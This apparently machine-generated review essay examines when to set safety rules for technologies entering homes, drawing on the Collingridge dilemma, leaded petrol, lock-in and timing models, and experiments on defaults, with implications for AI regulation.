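# When to Set Safety Rules for a Technology Entering the Home: Evidence from Cars, the Internet and Social Media, and What It Implies for AI

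## Why the timing of safety rules is hard

Households depend on safety rules for things they own, such as cars, wiring, telephones, social media accounts and, recently, AI systems that hold a conversation. A rule is usually easiest to set while few people own the product, but the case for it is then at its weakest because hardly anyone has seen how the product affects its owners. Years later the case may be strong, but by then the product is in most homes, and many people's work and daily routines depend on it staying as it is. Scholars of technology policy have debated the implications since at least 1980.

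Leaded petrol is an example. In the early 1920s American car engineers found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Lead poisoning then killed several workers at the Ethyl Corporation's additive factory, but the additive's backers insisted that the lead in exhaust fumes would not harm the public. Mike Sutton, who tells the story in *Chemistry World*, writes that Alice Hamilton of Harvard and Yandell Henderson of Yale disputed this at the time. A federal commission still endorsed leaded petrol in 1925, and half a century passed before the hazard became impossible to ignore. A refusal in 1925 would have hurt one new business. By the 1970s refiners and car makers in much of the world had built their trade around leaded fuel, and a ban could no longer undo all the harm. According to the European Environment Agency, lead from petrol and from older uses in pots and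 paint persists in soil, house dust and old paintwork.

A safety norm is any law, technical standard, product setting or shared habit meant to reduce harm from a technology, such as a limit on lead in fuel. The default is what happens if the user, or the engineer building on a system, makes no choice. Most drivers in the 1950s who simply asked for petrol got leaded petrol. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population, measured as the share that owns or uses it over time. Entrenchment means that a technology or its rules have become difficult to change because people, firms and other systems depend on them. Diffusion and entrenchment tend to rise together, but one can be high while the other is low. A product in every kitchen may be easy to change if its maker can alter it overnight with a software update, while a country with only a few nuclear power stations may find them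 very hard to give up.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge gave the problem its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's bad effects, he argued, people must know that the effects exist or are coming, and they must be able to change the technology. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, people know too little to justify control, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes the book's line that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

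Marvin Croy, in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), recast this as a formal argument. Anyone who wants to control a technology must either predict its consequences early or react to them as they unfold. Prediction is too unreliable to work, and reaction comes too late because the technology has become hard to change. Collingridge used the example of the car, whose design and use were easy to alter in 1908, when nobody could have foreseen how it would pollute the air. Simon Chesterman notes in *When to Regulate AI* (2023) that a British Royal Commission studied the risks of motor cars in 1906 and decided that the main one was dust.

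Leaded petrol fits this scheme less well than it first appears to, because by 1925 qualified people had warned of the danger but could not prove it. Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, discusses a mechanism closer to this case in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), drawing on work on fisheries by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters. They argued that when nobody is sure how much fishing a stock can bear, political pressure pushes the estimate toward more fishing. The early half of the dilemma therefore covers two situations. In one, nobody knows of the harm, and research is the obvious response. In the other, a few people suspect the harm but lose the argument, and the problem is how much proof a government demands before it acts.

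Lawyers call a related difficulty the pacing problem, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. It differs from the Collingridge dilemma, because a parliament that could pass a law in an afternoon would have no pacing problem but still would not know which law to pass. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, compares the two in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) and regards the dilemma as largely a restatement of the pacing problem.

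The effect of holding a product back depends on how its harms come to light. Some harms come to light with time, whether or not use expands (learning by waiting). A government that holds such a product back gives up its benefits for a while but still learns about the harms. Other harms come to light only as people adopt the technology (learning by use), so holding the product back also holds back the evidence. In formal models of when to act, the best timing depends on which kind of learning applies. Collingridge's argument relies on learning by use. In Parson's reading, it holds that a technology's effects show only once firms have deployed it widely and people have adjusted their behaviour around it.

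Collingridge thought the dilemma could be eased by keeping technologies from becoming rigid. He regarded better prediction as a dead end, since people who decide about a new technology cannot even list everything that might happen. He advised them to prefer "corrigible" decisions, meaning ones where a mistake is discovered quickly and cheaply, does little damage in the meantime, and takes little time or money to put right. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, a review of his work by Audley Genus and Andy Stirling (*Research Policy*, 2018), describes his practical programme as keeping several technical options open, choosing those with low fixed costs, moving in small steps and continuing to look for errors after adoption. He distrusted projects with long lead times, very large units and special infrastructure, and his cases included nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the American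 space shuttle. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma constantly but engage much less with the rest of his thinking.

Collingridge said that flexibility is generally expensive. Croy objects that nobody can tell early on how much of it is needed. A car designer who could not foresee smog in 1908 could not have estimated the cost of monitoring for it or the damage from failing to do so. Later mistakes might also turn out to be trivial. Advice to choose the option that is easiest to correct therefore requires some of the predictions that Collingridge had ruled out. Croy's objection is hard to answer for a refinery or a power station, where flexibility means spare capacity. It has less force where correction is easy to build in, as with an expiry date in a statute or a setting that the maker can change remotely.

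Croy proposes a more modest version. Some technologies' effects are easier to predict than others', and those of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. He would have developers always include some easily corrected designs among the alternatives they pursue, without requiring every technology to be easy to correct. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) still sees a use for foresight, and proposes studying possible futures as early as possible, along with regulation that can adapt quickly as people learn more.

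### What holds a technology in place

Collingridge argued that technologies become entrenched because they come to depend on one another, until changing one means changing many. In the home, several other factors add to this entrenchment.

The easiest difficulty to see is the installed base, the units or accounts already in use. A new rule on paint or exhausts applies only to products made from then on, so the old paint stays on the nursery wall. Parson writes that "we put millions of dirty cars on the road first" and only then started cleaning them up. Reaching the old units requires a retrofit, a safety feature added to products already in use, and somebody has to pay for it.

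Network effects, the gains a user gets from other people using the same product, make it hard to leave a product alone. A family that dislikes its messaging app cannot easily leave because the school class and the grandparents use it. Products built on top of a technology also make it hard to change. The shape of a wall socket matters little until every lamp and kettle in the country has a plug to fit it. Habit can have the same effect without any equipment, as parents find when they try to take a phone out of a child's bedroom after allowing it there for a year. A successful product also creates organised interests, people whose income depends on its staying as it is. The makers of lead additives, for example, had a strong financial reason to go on defending them.

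These forces do not fade at the same rate. Owners scrap old cars, so a rule for new cars spreads through the fleet over a couple of decades if it stays in force. A network effect gets stronger with each person who joins. Habit is the least predictable, and it can defeat a technically simple rule. It did so with the 1974 seat belt interlock, which kept new American cars from starting until the people in front had buckled up. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) concludes from such lock-in that the timing of regulation matters as much as its content. That seems right in general, but a legislator can't use it to choose a date.

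### Early, late or reversible

The best-known case for acting early comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner (1986), in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* He wrote that "by far the greatest latitude of choice exists the very first time" a society introduces a technique. After that, he argued, equipment, investment and habit fix the choice, and the flexibility is gone for practical purposes. Winner therefore compared innovations to laws that last for generations, and he wanted people to examine the details of a new machine just as carefully. His argument covered both the decision to adopt a technology and later design choices, such as the route of a power line.

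Winner's own essay includes a counterexample. Buses, buildings and pavements had long been inaccessible to people with disabilities, mostly through neglect. In the 1970s a movement of disabled Americans brought this to public attention, and designers and builders remade many of them. Even things built in concrete could be changed once enough people had accepted the expense.

In *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media* (2025), Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall, applies the early-action view to companion chatbots, AI systems designed or used for ongoing personal or emotional conversation. She argues that outsiders can influence a new technology's design and business model only for a short time. Academics called for privacy by design in social media for years, but by the time the public and policymakers listened, people were used to having little privacy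 and companies such as Meta had large interests to protect. Bernstein writes that the business models of AI companions are still unsettled and that a minimum age would meet less resistance now than later. She concedes that early rules may deprive society of benefits nobody yet knows about, and she suggests that age limits could be temporary.

Industry, like its critics, can influence early decisions about a technology. Rachel Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, gave Winner's passage as her reason for studying the US Senate's first series of hearings on AI oversight, in 2023 and 2024. Most of the 21 witnesses represented the technology industry.

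Those who would rather wait doubt that legislators can recognise the right rule in advance. Thierer calls his position "permissionless innovation". The R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises this as the view that experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted law should deal with specific abuses. In testimony to Congress, Thierer listed laws that already apply to AI, including civil rights statutes, product recall powers, the law on defective products and common-law remedies. In September 2025, he told the House Judiciary Committee that European regulation treats entrepreneurs as "guilty until proven innocent" of a theoretical future crime.

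In *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* (January 2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, challenges the comparison with social media by disputing the assumption that early rules would have produced a better online world. Americans still disagree about whether platforms should remove more speech or less, and about whether children would gain or lose from a ban. Congress has failed to pass a federal privacy law. ITIF doubts that legislators who cannot agree after two decades of evidence could have agreed at the start, around the time MySpace reached a million monthly users. This is a good reason to distrust any particular early rule, but it does not show that waiting does little harm, and some of today's deadlock may come from interests that grew up in the meantime.

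Gregory Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future* (January 2026), argues for restraint because laws also become hard to change. Legislators who act early have to guess where a technology is going. Their guesses can lock in its first designs and favour the large firms that help to write the rules and can afford to follow them. Revising a regulation is then so laborious that agencies stop trying, which lawyers call ossification. Dickinson would leave most new problems to judges, who can apply long-standing general principles on fraud, injury and contract case by case, and he wants new legislation to be "rare, modest, and general".

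Both camps rely on entrenchment. Winner and Bernstein fear that a bad design will become hard to change, and Dickinson fears the same of a bad rule. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, gives an example of each error: the 2001 American limits on stem-cell research, after which the country fell behind in the field, and two decades of inaction on social media. Relying on general law has a weakness, because it works best when an injured person can name the party responsible. In 1960, for example, no parent could have traced the lead in a child's blood to a particular car.

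Waiting can also become a reason never to act. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) argues that AI is already so widely used that strict regulation now would mostly stop good uses, such as scientific research, while malicious ones continued.

Other writers follow Collingridge in expecting early decisions to be wrong fairly often, so they try to make the errors easy to correct. Parson applies this to the rules themselves. He would let regulators step in earlier and on weaker evidence if they can tighten or loosen the controls as they learn, and he admits that this moves some authority from elected bodies to technical experts. For AI, *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) sets out what an institution needs to revise a decision after deployment. Somebody must record evidence of trouble, and a responsible authority must respond to it with reasons. That authority also needs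 the practical means to switch supplier, return to a simpler process or stop using the system. An advisory panel does not meet these requirements if its findings never reach the people who control the contract.

Chesterman reports a standing joke that this approach means shutting the barn door after the horse has bolted. The criticism has some force in the home. A hospital can write an exit into its contract, but a family that has bought a talking toy has an exit only if the maker or a regulator provided one beforehand, so reversibility also depends on an early choice.

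Despite the dilemma, Parson's review of environmental and safety regulation since 1980 found many risks under reasonable control. Regulators coped well when a new product did harm in a familiar way, such as through fumes from combustion. They also coped well with civil aviation, where a limited number of competent operators could build precautions into their equipment and routines. They struggled when the way a product did harm was new to science, as with the gases that thin the ozone layer, or when the risk depended on how people behaved with a product, as with smartphones and social media. Parson also counts AI among the hard cases because the name covers so many different things.

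Much of the technology now entering homes resembles the difficult cases in that record. Parson's groups are one scholar's classification of cases he chose, and he says that they overlap. Still, they are evidence against the idea that the chance to set safety rules ends for a whole technology at once. Refiners eventually removed the lead from petrol, for example, but some of it remains in house dust. The question for any technology entering the home is therefore which kinds of safety norm become hard to establish as it spreads, and how quickly.

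## Economic models of lock-in and of when to act

Economists have modeled both halves of the Collingridge dilemma mathematically. Models of lock-in, which date from the 1980s, explain why a technology can become harder to displace with each new user. Models of timing, most of them written since 2023 with AI in mind, deal with how quickly people should adopt a technology that may prove harmful. These models can show which assumptions a conclusion rests on, but not whether those assumptions hold for a particular technology, such as cars or chatbots.

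### How a small lead becomes permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur set out the standard model of lock-in in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and published the journal version in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Users arrive one at a time in random order, pick whichever is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, either because makers learn from experience or because of network effects. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of a track gauge, which benefits a railway more when more of the connecting railways use it.

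Suppose that a user who prefers A values it 10 units more than B when neither has any users, and that each earlier adopter adds 0.5 units to a technology's value. This user will choose B once it leads by more than 20 adopters, because that lead is worth more than 10 units. From then on, every new user chooses B, including those who would otherwise prefer A, so B's lead keeps growing.

Until one side reaches that point, the gap between A and B changes at random. It rises by one when someone who prefers A arrives and falls by one when someone who prefers B does, and each is equally likely. If the two groups' preferences are equally strong, each technology has an even chance of winning, and the contest lasts 441 arrivals on average. Nobody can predict the winner from the users' tastes or the technologies' merits. When a technology instead loses value as it spreads, as hydroelectric power does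 once engineers have used the best dam sites, the chance events average out and both technologies keep a share of the market.

The winner need not be the better technology. Suppose all users are alike, A starts with a value of 10 and gains 0.5 per adopter, and B starts at zero but gains 1 per adopter. Each user picks A because B has no adopters and is therefore worth nothing to them. After 40 adopters, A is worth 30 to the next person, but B would have been worth 40 if those 40 people had chosen it instead.

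Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies would not easily undo lock-in, and in the first example the cost of doing so depends on timing. A subsidy of 5 units on A, offered from the first user, raises A's chance of winning from 50% to about 74%. If the government instead waits until B has won and leads by 22 adopters, a subsidy of just over 1 unit would bring back a user who prefers A. At a lead of 100 it takes more than 40 units, and at a lead of 1,000 more than 490. The subsidy needed rises steadily with B's lead and does not jump at the moment of lock-in.

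Arthur deliberately kept the model simple. Its users cannot delay their purchase, they ignore what later users will choose, and no company owns either technology or cuts its price to win. Users also know exactly what each option will do for them, so the model has no hidden harms. It explains why a design might persist, but whether that is bad depends on what people later learn about the design.

### The dispute over the keyboard

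The most famous example of lock-in comes from *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), by the economic historian Paul David. Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, spent about six years rearranging the keys of his typewriter so that the metal typebars would jam less often. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873 and nearly completed the layout still in use. At the start of the 1880s the United States had little more than 5,000 of these machines. Rival designs with no typebars to jam soon appeared, some with a more sensible layout. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of those rivals began to offer QWERTY as well.

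David's explanation centres on touch typing. It arrived in the late 1880s, and teachers taught it on Remington's layout. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and typists learned the layout they expected to find in offices. Manufacturers could rearrange the keys cheaply, but typists could not cheaply relearn them, so the machines came to fit the typists. In this account, the entrenched part was a skill that thousands of people had each paid to acquire, rather than the hardware.

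David also held that the industry had settled on the wrong layout. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey had patented in 1932. According to David, these showed that the cost of retraining a group of typists on it would be recovered within ten days of full-time work. *The Fable of the Keys*, by the economists Liebowitz and Margolis, reexamined the typing tests, the ergonomic studies and the early competition between keyboards. It found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior and judged it about as good as any alternative. A later trial for the US government's General Services Administration, described in the encyclopedia entry *Dvorak keyboard layout*, gives this view some support. Typists needed 100 hours of retraining to regain their old speed on the Dvorak layout, and retraining them had no advantage over giving QWERTY typists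 more practice. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, went further and argued that each national variant of the layout was an efficient response to local needs.

The critics have the stronger argument about keyboards. Arthur's reasoning still holds, since a good design can become just as hard to displace as a bad one, but its best-known illustration no longer shows a market stuck with an inferior product. Anyone who claims that markets often get stuck this way needs other examples. David was careful on this point from the start, writing that his story "does not establish how much of the world works this way". He continued to defend the wider idea, and in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* (1997) he called his critics' way of classifying such cases misleading as a guide to policy.

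Keyboards are a weak test of how lock-in affects safety. People who type on a poor layout bear most of the harm themselves, so they have a reason to look for a better one, whereas a dangerous product may hurt someone other than the person who chose it. Joshua Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, gives more relevant examples. Heavy-water nuclear reactors initially had lower running costs than light-water ones and were probably safer, but the US Navy chose light water for its submarines, and private companies followed with civilian power stations. By the time of the Three Mile Island accident, other designs had fallen far behind. Gans contrasts this with leaded petrol and the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, where governments forced a change to alternatives that cost more at the time, and the rules also encouraged research that improved them. Lock-in raised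 the price of safety in all three cases, but it did not always prevent a change to something safer.

### Timing when harms show up as time passes

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman model the adoption of a new technology when nobody yet knows whether it is dangerous. Each sector of their economy starts with an old technology and can switch to the new one, which improves faster. At some point the new technology may bring a "disaster", meaning that it turns out to have seriously harmful uses. Every sector still using it then suffers damage, which is larger the more capable the technology has become. After a disaster, each sector using the new technology has a probability η (eta) of being unable to return to the old one.

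Let μ (mu) be society's estimate of the chance that a disaster is coming, given that none has happened yet. If one is coming, it arrives at an average rate of λ (lambda) per year. Each quiet year is then mildly good news, and the estimate falls according to this equation:

rate of change of μ = −λμ(1 − μ)

Acemoglu and Lensman start μ, the estimated probability that a disaster will ever happen, at 20%. They set λ at 0.05, so a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimate falls to about 8%, and after 40 it falls to about 3%. The equation does not include the number of sectors using the technology, so learning depends only on how much time passes without a disaster.

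A sector should adopt the new technology when this condition holds:

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) − (α − d)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the qualities of the new and old technologies, which grow at rates g_N and g_O. α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, d is the damage per unit of its quality after a disaster, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. The left side is the extra output from switching today. The bracket on the right is the lasting loss to a sector stuck after a disaster. It consists of the output the sector would get if it could return to the old technology, plus the new technology's damage minus its own output. The factor μλη is the chance per year that a disaster strikes and leaves the sector stuck.

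Over time μ falls and the new technology's productivity advantage grows, so one sector after another meets the condition, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. If η were zero, the right side would be zero. Every sector should then switch as soon as the new technology produced more than the old, however severe the possible disaster, because it could always switch back.

The most surprising result is that a technology that improves faster should take longer to reach full adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman compared new technologies that improve by 2.6% and 3.8% a year with an old one that improves by 2%. Full adoption should take about 40 years for the slower new technology and almost 60 for the faster one. Their adoption condition, with their numbers, also implies that the first sectors should adopt the faster technology after about 9 years and the slower one after about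 18, but that from around year 22 the faster technology should be in fewer sectors.

This result has two causes. A technology that improves quickly would also do more damage in a disaster. Its benefits also lie further in the future and are so large that a few years' delay hardly reduces them. The result holds only when the damage in a sector would exceed what the new technology produces there. When damages are smaller, a faster-growing technology should be adopted faster, as common sense would suggest. The paper therefore doesn't support a general rule that rapid progress calls for delay.

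Companies left to themselves adopt the technology too early in this model, because they count only the part of the damage that falls on them. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. A sector that could do great harm to the public but little to its own firms will be among the first to adopt, when it should be among the last. A tax set separately for each sector could correct both errors. It should eventually fall to zero only if λ is greater than g_N, meaning that society learns about the danger faster than the technology improves. Where such taxes are impractical, Acemoglu and Lensman show that it can still be better than doing nothing to bar the technology from the sectors with the most potential for harm until a set date and leave the rest free. They compare this rule with the European Union's AI Act, whose proposed text put heavier duties on "high risk" uses.

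### Timing when harms show up only through use

Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, reached a very different conclusion by changing one assumption. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), society learns about a technology's harms by using it rather than by waiting. The model has two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of people who adopt it. The harm is therefore certain to be discovered if everyone adopts, but if nobody does, society enters the second period knowing no more than it did at the start.

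A numerical example shows the difference. Suppose the technology brings a benefit of 1 per period if everyone uses it, and does damage of 3 per period if it is harmful. It has a 30% chance of being harmful, and people value the second period at 0.9 times the first.

Suppose first that adoption is reversible. If everyone adopts, the first period is worth 1 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.1 on average. By the end of that period, people know whether the technology is harmful. There is a 70% chance that it is harmless and they keep using it; otherwise they stop. The second period is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the total is 0.73. If nobody adopts at first, people face the same gamble in the second period, when it is worth only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The best choice is full adoption at once, and most of its value comes from what people learn.

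Now suppose that adoption cannot be undone. If a share x of people adopts in the first period and the harm comes to light, each of them suffers a net loss of 2 in the second. If the technology is harmful but nobody notices, everyone adopts in the second period and loses 2. Summed over all the possibilities, the total value is 0.09 + 0.64x − 0.54x². It peaks at 0.28 when x is 0.64/1.08, or about 59%, compared with 0.19 under full adoption. Some people should still adopt in the first period, because otherwise nobody would learn whether the technology is harmful, but the other 41% should wait for what the first period reveals.

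The same numbers can also be used to model learning by waiting, which Gans calls "lab learning". This version assumes a 50% chance that a harm is exposed in the first period, however many people use the technology. The table gives the best first-period choice in each case, with its total value in brackets.

| | Harm shows only through use | Harm has a 50% chance of showing with time |
|---|---|---|
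| Adoption can be undone | Everyone adopts (0.73) | Everyone adopts (0.46) |
| Adoption cannot be undone | About 59% adopt (0.28) | Nobody adopts yet (0.36) |

A complete pause is the best choice only in the bottom right-hand cell, where adoption is permanent and waiting is informative. With these payoffs, waiting is informative enough to justify a pause if it has more than about a 19% chance of exposing the harm.

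Learning by use can justify adopting a technology even when its expected damage exceeds its benefit. Without learning, society should adopt only if the chance of harm, μ, is below one third, the ratio of benefit to damage. With b for the benefit, d for the damage and δ for the discount factor, full adoption of a reversible technology is worthwhile as long as μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), which here is 1.9/3.9, or about 49%. Gans's 2024 manuscript prints the denominator as d − δb, a sign error that would raise the limit to about 90%, where adoption produces a clear loss. For an irreversible technology the limit is about 37%, and just below it only partial adoption is worthwhile. At a 36% chance of harm, for example, about 44% of people should adopt first. The sign error does not affect the paper's main conclusion, retained in Gans's published version (2025), that learning by use generally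 favours faster adoption, and more so when adoption can be undone.

Gans thinks testing before release works well where the process under study behaves the same way in the laboratory as in the world, as with medicines, building materials and the physical safety of goods. He expects it to work less well where a product changes how people behave. A new social media algorithm, for example, might look harmless in a short trial but have wider effects once millions of people have adjusted to it. Most worries about screens and chatbots in the home concern how these products change the way people behave.

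Gans's assumption that the chance of discovering a harm rises in proportion to use is questionable. Where a harm affects users individually, a careful study of a few thousand homes may reveal as much as release to a whole country. Wide use is needed only to detect harms that arise from wide use itself, such as the pressure on a child whose classmates are all on the same app. Gans's advice is more cautious than a quick reading of his model might suggest. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he wrote that the effects of AI are probably hard to reverse, and he recommended more small-scale experiments rather than a pause.

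Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, derive a similar policy from a different problem. Developers may be more optimistic about their product than the regulator is, and the regulator cannot observe their expectations, so a tax on expected harm fails. Under the paper's policy, the regulator first decides whether an AI system may go straight to the public or must pass through a limited trial. After a trial, the regulator either allows release or has the system withdrawn.

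In Gans's model of two rival technologies, people learn by use about the harms of the one they adopt and nothing about the other. If everyone adopts A and A proves harmful, the harms of B are still unknown. A regulator who orders a switch would therefore move the public from a known harm to an unknown one. Gans adds that sometimes it can be better to do more research on the leading technology, so that its benefits come to outweigh its harm, than to develop the alternative. He generally prefers making firms liable for the harm they cause to banning a technology in advance.

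### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Real products usually produce both kinds of evidence, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines them in one model. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up its technology, which could mean the number of users or the power of the system. The two kinds of evidence can interact, since a side effect may appear only after a product has been in wide use for long enough. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks because it bears less of the harm or keeps more of the gain.

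The regulator does not know what the firm has learned or will learn, so Koh and Sanguanmoo looked for the policy with the best guaranteed result whatever the firm's private information turns out to be. Under that policy, the regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information, then makes that path a ceiling. The firm may expand up to the ceiling without being taxed, but may not go above it. The regulator raises the ceiling more quickly or more slowly as evidence comes in. For a companion chatbot, for instance, it might allow a million households in the first year and three million in the second if the first year's records gave no cause for alarm.

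Under such a ceiling, a firm eager to grow will stay below the limit only if it has seen something worrying or expects to learn something worth waiting for, and the public gains from its caution in either case. If the firm has learned nothing beyond what the regulator knows, the public does as well as it would with the regulator in control. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove a result for technologies that can take only a finite number of levels. Of the policies with the guarantee, this ceiling is the only one that the regulator would never later want to replace with a better one. This matters because firms may delay or rush if they expect the rules to change.

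Taxes alone do not offer the same protection. Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), assumes that learning comes only from developing the technology further. It shows that a tax rising steadily with development can then fail badly, whereas a fixed upper limit on development prevents the failure. The tax can fail because of what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism": a firm that has received no bad news remains just hopeful enough to take the next step when a regulator with the same beliefs would stop.

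The guarantee depends on the regulator's own knowledge, because the cap is based on what the regulator would do by itself. A poorly informed regulator would set a poor cap and never find out. Koh and Sanguanmoo give legislators a reason to prefer an adjustable cap to a ban or a tax, but they don't say what the cap should be, who should set it or how to enforce it.

### What the models take for granted

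In the timing models, the estimated chance of serious harm falls the longer no disaster is reported. This is reasonable for a disaster that everyone would notice, but not for slow harm. Suppose an official in 1925 had put the chance of serious harm from leaded petrol at 20% and revised it each year using Acemoglu and Lensman's equation, with their value for λ. By 1960, having heard of no disaster, the official would have put it at about 4%, while lead was still building up in soil and house dust. The estimate is misleading because in their model the damage begins on the day it becomes known. When harm is gradual and nobody is measuring it, a decade without reported harm is weak evidence of safety.

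These models also treat safety mainly as a matter of how many people use a technology and how soon. Most household safety norms, such as seat belts and child-safe default settings, change what a product does to its users without changing how many people use it. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that they left out choices about how people use a new technology, and that faster adoption could become the right course if rules could prevent misuse. However, Gans points out that the less damage a technology can do, the less there is to gain from adopting it quickly to learn about that damage.

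Reversibility matters most, but none of these economists measured it. Arthur assumes that users never change their choice. Gans analysed only full reversibility and full irreversibility. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the level of a technology can never fall, and their 2024 paper justifies this by saying that people who have learnt to build bombs will always know how. That is true of knowledge, but a company can withdraw a talking toy from sale even though its engineers still know how to make one. Acemoglu and Lensman took their growth rates from a published forecast and based their disaster probability on a survey of AI experts, but they assumed a value of 50% for η, their measure of irreversibility. If η is 10% and everything else in their slower-growth example stays the same, full adoption should take about 22 years instead of a little over 40.

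They also hold η constant as the technology spreads. Arthur's model suggests that it should rise, because each new user makes it harder to persuade the next one to choose something else. If so, early adopters risk being stuck themselves and make it more likely that later adopters will be too, so a calculation with a constant η understates the case for a slow start.

Engineers and legislators can also change η before the first sale, for example by requiring a way to update the product remotely or to move a family's data to another service. Collingridge said that such flexibility is expensive, and Gans's two-period example gives an idea of its value. Where harms come to light only through use, being able to undo adoption raises the total value from 0.28 to 0.73. That gain of 0.45 is nearly half of what the technology yields in a full period of harmless use. Where waiting has an even chance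 of exposing the harm, the gain is only 0.10. In this example, being able to undo adoption is worth most for products that are hardest to test before they reach people's homes.

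## Experiments on defaults, switching and norm change

Models of lock-in depend on assumptions about how readily people leave a setting or product that others share. Experiments can test those assumptions, though only on a small scale. In some, people kept a pension default that hardly anyone had chosen before it became the default. In others, people left an inferior product within a single session. In still others, they stayed on social media platforms they would have paid to see switched off.

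### Do defaults stick?

The best-known evidence comes from a large American health care and insurance company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan on 1 April 1998 unless they opted out. Before then, employees had to fill in a form or telephone to join. The company set the new employees' contributions at 3% of pay and put the money in a low-risk money market fund, though they could change either at any time. Because the company did not assign employees at random, *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) compared people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after, when both groups had 3 to 15 months' service. Participation was 37% among those hired before the change and 86% among those hired after. The company also dropped a one-year waiting period on the same day, but this seems to have made almost no difference.

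The default influenced how much people saved as well as whether they saved. In the later group, 61% kept both the 3% rate and the money market fund, a combination that only about 1% of earlier recruits had chosen. Some of the 61% would probably have picked a higher rate without the default. Among those in the plan, the average contribution fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%. If non-participants count as zero, average saving rose only from about 2.7% of pay to 3.8%, even though participation more than doubled.

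The company applied the new default only to new recruits. Fifteen months after the change, only about half of the people hired in the year before it had joined, although all of them were free to. A technology company that makes a safer setting the default for new accounts but leaves old accounts alone could expect a similar gap.

The effect looks smaller over a working life. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. It compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. A projection from first-year contributions, which is roughly what the early research would suggest, put the gain in saving at 2.6% of income. The gain fell to 0.6% when the study followed employees for longer and allowed for job changes and withdrawals.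 Employees who left a firm cashed out 42% of their balances, and many left too early to keep all of their employer's contributions. People without the default also caught up by raising their own contributions, so some of the saving it produced would have happened later anyway.

Automatic increases fared worse than automatic enrolment. In 21 plans, 43% of employees accepted the first scheduled increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Each annual increase takes a little more of people's pay, which gives them a new reason to opt out.

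Defaults also influence choices outside pensions. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants, in areas such as health care, shopping and green energy. Each dataset compared opting out with opting in. Making an option the default raised its uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices.

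The effects varied very widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten showed no clear effect and two were negative. About 98% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Looking for the causes, Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger effects where the default looked like a recommendation, or like something people already had and would be giving up. Effects were also larger for consumer purchases than for other decisions, and smaller for environmental ones.

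The effort of opting out made no detectable difference to the effect of defaults, but few of the studies made opting out hard. Governments sometimes do, as in Chile, which once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards and later required a notarised statement. Together, the factors that Jachimowicz and colleagues tested left most of the variation unexplained, so the 27-point average is a poor forecast for any particular safety setting.

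People are more likely to override a default if they distrust whoever chose it, and if they have time to think. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) reports four experiments on timing, one with a nationally representative sample. Defaults had a clear advantage when people decided quickly and little or none when they took longer. A parent hurrying through the set-up screens of a new tablet will probably accept the maker's defaults, but a teenager who has a free evening and badly wants a blocked feature probably won't.

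In the pension study, Madrian and Shea found that 74% of employees earning under $20,000 stayed with the full default, compared with 30% of those earning $70,000 to $79,000. The groups most likely to join under the old rules were also the most likely to choose their own rate or fund under the new ones. A default therefore has the most influence over people who would otherwise have done nothing, which is useful if the default is safe and harmful if it is not.

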